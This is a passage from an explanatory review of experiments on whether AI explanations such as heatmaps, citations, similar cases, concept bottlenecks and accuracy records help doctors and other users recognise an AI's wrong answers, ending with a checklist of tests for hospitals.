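Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helped radiologists to recognise the AI's errors. The last column shows that radiologists who saw it rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, but only about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The step-by-step group did follow correct diagnoses more often. It also received more accurate advice, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right in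 that format than when it gave only a diagnosis. That extra case could raise the group's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

Step-by-step reasoning still had some advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, though few cases remained. The trial is decent evidence that doctors do well with this format, but weak evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

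Other experiments also found that explanations increased people's agreement with the model rather than improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 74.6% of correct advice when given written explanations, up from 69.9%, but they did not override more of the wrong advice. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that when answers came with persuasive explanations, people's trust barely fell if the answers were wrong.

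Doctors still prefer written explanations to heatmaps. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 doctors and medical students to rate how understandable explanations of chest X-rays were, from 1 to 5. Heatmaps averaged 2.73, written reports 3.70, and a report with a box around the finding 4.18. Showing no explanation scored 3.24, better than a heatmap. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong diagnoses, unlike in Kayser and colleagues' study. However, each format came with only one right and one wrong answer from the AI, so the choice of cases could explain the difference.

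Cited sources give doctors something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer.

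| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Doctors had good reason to be swayed by the citations, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors found support, compared with 65.8% of the others. But in the few cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct diagnosis in 15 of 23. These numbers are small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to see good or bad citations, so the cases with misleading support may have been harder.

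Lack and colleagues would discourage models from giving users reasons, while keeping chains of thought for improving accuracy and moderating outputs. That seems premature for doctors, since those in the Spitzer and Chanda trials did better with the AI's text than without any AI. Still, the best results for written reasoning come from METR, where a program searched thousands of full transcripts for one particular kind of fault, whereas a doctor has only a short summary about one patient.

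## What makes an explanation useful to someone checking a system?

An explanation helps someone find a system's wrong answers if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong, or if it gives the person a quick way to check the answer. Heatmaps of X-rays mostly do neither. A few of the alternatives researchers have tested improved decisions, but most of the gains came from people following correct advice more often.

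### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 900 right. A doctor looks at the explanation for each answer and marks it as odd if something seems wrong to her. The table uses invented figures to compare a good warning sign with a poor one.

| | Odd for 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | Odd for 30% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Odd explanations | 240 | 255 |
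| Wrong answers among them | 60 | 30 |
| Chance of error if the explanation looks odd | 25% | 11.8% |
| Chance of error if it looks normal | 5.3% | 9.4% |

Without any explanation, the chance of error is 10%. It is 25% when the good sign is present and only about 12% when the poor one is. The doctor would expect to find 60 errors by rechecking 240 X-rays with the good sign, compared with 24 if she chose 240 at random. The poor sign finds 30 errors, while rechecking the same number of X-rays at random would find about 26.

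The same calculation in odds works for any system:

odds of error afterwards = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers that look odd / share of right answers that look odd)

Before the checker sees any warning sign, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. The good warning sign has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance of error. The poor sign has a ratio of only 1.2, which raises the chance to about 12%. An explanation that looks equally sensible beside right and wrong answers has a ratio of 1, so however convincing it is, it does not change the odds of an error.

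Even with the good sign, three quarters of odd explanations accompany correct answers, so the doctor should respond to one by looking again rather than reversing the answer. This matters more as systems improve, because if the AI is right 99% of the time, the same sign raises the chance of error from 1% to about 3%.

The ratio also depends on who views the explanation, because a radiologist may notice something odd that a patient would miss. It can also overstate how much the explanation helps someone who already has other information. If odd explanations mostly accompany low-confidence answers, a doctor who can see the model's confidence learns little more from them.

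### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In one of its examples, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence about his birth in a trusted article. The reader can confirm the answer in seconds, without searching the article.

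An explanation can fail this test even if it is faithful. For example, an AI might label a film review as positive and highlight the praise for the special effects and the theme. But the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can only discover this by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

The time saved is easy to work out. Let T be the time it takes to do the task, c the time it takes to check an answer, and p the share of answers that are right. Someone who checks every answer, and does the task herself whenever the answer fails, spends on average

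c + (1 − p) × T

If a task takes 10 minutes, a check takes 2, and the AI is right 90% of the time, the average time per task is 3 minutes. This assumes that the check never gives the wrong verdict.

If people could always tell whether an AI's answer was right, even a very inaccurate AI would help them. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels 80% of pictures correctly on her own and gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. She accepts its right answers and labels the other pictures herself, so she reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would reach 98%. Real gains would usually be smaller, because the cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

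Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 combinations of study and task. People working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone in all five combinations where the explanation let them verify the answer, including trivia and maze tasks. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the team did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. A fairer test would have people classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

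Few high-stakes tasks resemble the question about Einstein. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to make the diagnosis. A lender can't check in advance whether an applicant will repay, and of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default. Fok and Weld think that explanations of such answers can at best expose a blatant fault, such as a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung. They say this seldom leads to better decisions because a model can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer and a bad reason for a right one. In the calculation above, the first problem lowers the share of wrong answers that look odd, and the second raises the share of right answers that do.

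They also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the person can verify the answer. This fits the brain-scan trial, where even an unfaithful mark could help a reader find the bleeding. The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer, since that requires knowing how the model works.

### Similar past cases

A system can show similar earlier cases instead of a heatmap. It compares the model's vector for the new image with its vectors for images with known labels, then displays the closest matches. The person checking the system can then judge the resemblance for themselves.

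Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested how explanations affect people's decisions about mushroom picking, where a mistake can be fatal. Their 501 participants used an imaginary phone app that identified mushrooms from photographs, and decided which ones they would pick. One group saw no explanations. The others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, similar mushrooms, or maps that also named the features the network had responded to. Seeing similar mushrooms improved decisions the most.

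The team had already found that showing people similar mushrooms and heatmaps together improved their decisions, first with 410 people online and then with 328 visitors to an art festival who hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, most of the visitors who saw explanations said they had mainly looked at the similar mushrooms. But neither study could show which of the two types of explanation had helped, so the researchers then tested them separately.

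All the explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or accept a right one. But the researchers picked the photographs by hand to include both reassuring and worrying explanations, so the study shows that people can use a good warning sign but doesn't show how often a real app would provide one.

The results for skin disease are less encouraging. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study of laypeople and primary care doctors, reports results for 623 laypeople who judged whether moles were melanomas. Each person saw 12 moles, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

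| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with confidence alone, the similar images added 2.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 2.4 points when it was wrong. They made people follow the AI more, and there was no sign that they helped anyone recognise its errors.

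The choice of images may explain the difference between the two studies. In the skin study, every similar image had the same label as the AI's answer, so a harmless mole that the AI called a melanoma appeared next to real melanomas that looked like it. The mushroom app listed several possible species and showed the closest example of each, so a user could notice that her mushroom looked more like the second species than the first. This is only a guess, since the tasks and participants also differed.

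A small experiment with doctors also used examples only of the disease the AI had diagnosed. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) had 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. For some of the X-rays, the physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and four other X-rays on which doctors had confirmed the same disease. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

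| Help | X-rays the AI got right | X-rays the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples worked better than the other kinds of help. But the examples' 5-point advantage over the bare diagnosis is well within the margin of error, and it disappeared when the AI was wrong. Physicians without help also did much worse on the X-rays the AI got wrong (first row), so those X-rays were harder. Over all 12 X-rays, physicians with examples were right about 55% of the time, while the AI alone was right on two thirds.

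### Concepts that a person can correct

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A neural network g first decides which of a short list of concepts are present in the input x. A much simpler function f then computes the answer from that list alone:

answer = f(g(x))

Suppose a model for pneumonia uses two concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = −2 + 3 × (cloudy area in the lung) + 1 × (blurred edge of the heart)

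If the network detects both, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%. A radiologist who sees that the "cloudy area" is only the shadow of a rib can switch that concept off, which lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. She can check each concept separately and see how much it affects the result, even if she can't verify "pneumonia" at a glance.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people. Each person either judged whether ten emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure", or sorted ten sparrows into two species, with concepts such as "striped chest". The AI was right about eight of the ten, and participants were not told the right answers.

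| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three groups with an AI could be due to chance. But on the emails the AI got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the AI's answer. A checker needs this kind of improvement, and few of the experiments on explanations have found it. The researchers found no clear gain of this kind on the birds, or among people who could also change the concepts.

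People were fairly good at noticing which concepts were wrong, particularly on the birds, where they changed 33% of the concepts the model had misjudged and 5% of those it had got right. For the emails, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a message creates time pressure, the figures were 22% and 9%. Decisions on the birds were correct 88% of the time when people changed a concept and 79% when they changed nothing, but changing a concept made no difference on the emails.

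About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on the birds to 86%, significantly better than with the AI's answer alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the feature may simply have been more motivated. They doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding people who never used the feature made no difference on the emails.

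Bad concept labels can undermine the whole approach. The bird photographs came from a public collection that assigns features to a whole species, so a sparrow photographed from behind may still count as showing a striped chest. The researchers had to check their images by hand. The first stage is also an ordinary neural network, so it could output "cloudy area" because it has detected the grain of a portable scanner. The radiologist would notice the error only when the lung is visibly clear.

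### Advice split by source

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan, blood tests and a patient's history. If such a system shows what each source suggests, a doctor could be more careful when the sources disagree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested both this idea and written explanations. Its 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. All of them saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.

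With the separate verdicts, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% versus 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%). Seeing the two verdicts changed people's decisions when the verdicts agreed but made little difference when they conflicted.

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as confirmation. Agreement may well be informative in a real system, and the experiment can't show how people would respond if it were. A hospital could check its own records to see whether errors are more common when the verdicts conflict. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

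None of the groups did as well as the AI. People were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, depending on what they saw. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### The system's record on similar cases

A system can also report how often it has been right about similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built this for a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a decision tree to predict where the model would make mistakes. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and the display showed the model's accuracy for the group each person belonged to, for example 82.5%.

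The researchers compared this with other kinds of help in an experiment with 272 people. Each person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Answer, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer, and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

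Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. The overall accuracy of 80% was the same for every case, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

The AI was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these 8 so that the number displayed, either the AI's accuracy on similar people or its confidence, was appropriately low in half of them and misleadingly high in the other half. When the accuracy on similar people was low, the odds that people followed the wrong answer were 45% lower than when they saw the AI's answer alone. When it was misleadingly high, the odds were 88% higher. Confidence shifted the odds in the same directions, and the differences between the two displays could be due to chance.

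A later article based on the same experiment, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), recommends this kind of display to hospitals and calls it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures don't support that, because in those cases people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people followed the wrong answer more often than people who saw only the answer.

Still, a record of past accuracy has an advantage over a heatmap because nobody has to judge whether it looks plausible. At the two hospitals in Hanoi, a doctor would have learned much more from a note that at least 70% of the convolutional network's infiltration calls had been false alarms than from the heatmap. The hospitals would have needed their own labelled cases and a sensible definition of a similar case to produce that note.

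### Designs that slow people down

Some designs change when people see the AI's answer rather than what is shown with it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before accepting an answer. In the simplest version, people make their own decision first. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and doctors did worse if they had seen the suggestion first.

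*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, in an online experiment where 199 people chose which ingredient on a plate to replace. But it takes extra time and effort, and people who commit to an answer first may stick with it even when they shouldn't. In *Calibrating Reliance*, where medical professionals always decided first, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than overreliance. A hospital should therefore find out which mistake its doctors make more often before it introduces cognitive forcing.

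In a more ambitious design, the system presents evidence for and against several answers without recommending one, and the person has to choose. Fok and Weld illustrate the benefit with the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. If the AI draws the shortest route to each exit, anyone can compare them, whereas drawing only the route to the recommended exit doesn't show whether another is closer. They predict this benefit but did not test it.

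Listing the alternatives isn't enough by itself. Radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, each with a short reason, gave its wrong diagnosis more often than those who saw only one. They still had to work out which disease the patient had, whereas someone shown three routes through a maze can find the answer from the routes alone.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin proposes using models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation can't match the model in every case, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones those are. The user then has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the answer. Rudin would therefore not allow an opaque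 model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

This is easiest for tables of meaningful facts, as with the three rules that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's example for images is a network that learns prototypes, which are small parts of training images that are typical of a class. For a new image, the network finds the patch that best matches each prototype and adds up the similarities:

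score for a class = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ is the similarity to the first prototype and w₁ is its learned weight. For a photograph of a sparrow, the user might see that its head resembles one training bird's head and its wing resembles another's. The explanation is faithful by construction in the sense that the prototype network computes its answer from these similarities, whereas the skin app only showed similar images alongside its answer.

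But the network measures similarity between its own internal vectors, and that similarity may not correspond to what a person sees. Two patches of lung could match because both are cloudy or because both are grainy, and putting them side by side doesn't show which. The scanner problem therefore remains even in a model that counts as interpretable.

Faithfulness also doesn't make an answer easier to verify. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people's decisions did not differ significantly between those using an interpretable model and those using post hoc explanations. They also cite an experiment with prototypes and heatmaps in which people using the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Size is a problem too, because nobody can check an answer by reading through thousands of weighted features, even if the model simply adds them up.

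Critics also worry that an interpretable model could be less accurate and miss more cancers, which would harm patients. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and she seems to be right for many tabular datasets. It is much less clear that an interpretable model could do as well on scans, or match vision-language models at answering open questions. A developer can settle this for a particular task by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same cases.

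Her argument is more persuasive for people who inspect whole models than for a doctor treating one patient. Anyone familiar with pneumonia could have spotted a written rule that asthma lowers the risk from it, and a developer could have deleted the rule before the model reached a hospital.

### What different checkers need

An unreliable explanation can still be useful to a developer. If a heatmap wrongly suggests that a model relies on a shortcut, the developer wastes an afternoon testing it, and one real discovery can justify many failed tests. For this reason, Fok and Weld limit their criticism to advice on individual decisions, and think explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits.

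A regulator usually judges a system over many cases, so it needs error rates for different hospitals and groups of people, and results from tests that remove a suspected shortcut. It should also choose the cases itself, because a company that picks its own examples can easily find a few hundred sensible-looking heatmaps, even for a bad model.

Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance they could act on in their own work, while the experts were more concerned with technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they suggest that a warning should come with an action to take, such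 as asking a colleague for a second reading.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on the clinician's experience. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, says in Zewe's article that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". A hospital that tests an explanation on senior radiologists learns little about how it will affect trainees.

The person affected by a decision usually can't judge a heatmap or a list of weights, but she knows things about herself that others don't. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can see at once that the lender used her income from three years ago, even though she can't verify a prediction that she will default. She therefore needs to see which facts the system used and how different facts would have changed the result. European law already gives her something close to this.

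Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an AI that helps patients prepare for an appointment by listing what they have noticed, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask. This leaves the diagnosis to someone who can check it.

### Tests to run before relying on an explanation

A hospital that wants its doctors to treat odd explanations as warnings can test the idea first, and give it up if the explanations fail steps 2, 3 or 5:

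1. Collect local cases with known answers, including enough errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 500 cases will contain about 50 errors. If 60% of those have odd explanations, the true share could still be about 14 points higher or lower.
2. Ask people like the eventual users, who don't know the right answers, to mark each explanation as odd or normal. Divide the share of wrong answers they mark as odd by the share of right answers. If the result is close to 1, the explanation is no use as a warning.
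3. Compare cases in which the AI was about equally confident. If odd explanations no longer go with errors, show doctors the confidence instead.
4. If anyone will treat the explanation as the model's reason, hide or change what it highlights, do the same to random areas of equal size, and compare the effects on the answer.
5. Give some users the advice alone and others the advice with the explanation, at random. Count their mistakes separately for right and wrong advice.
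6. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the scanners or the mix of patients.
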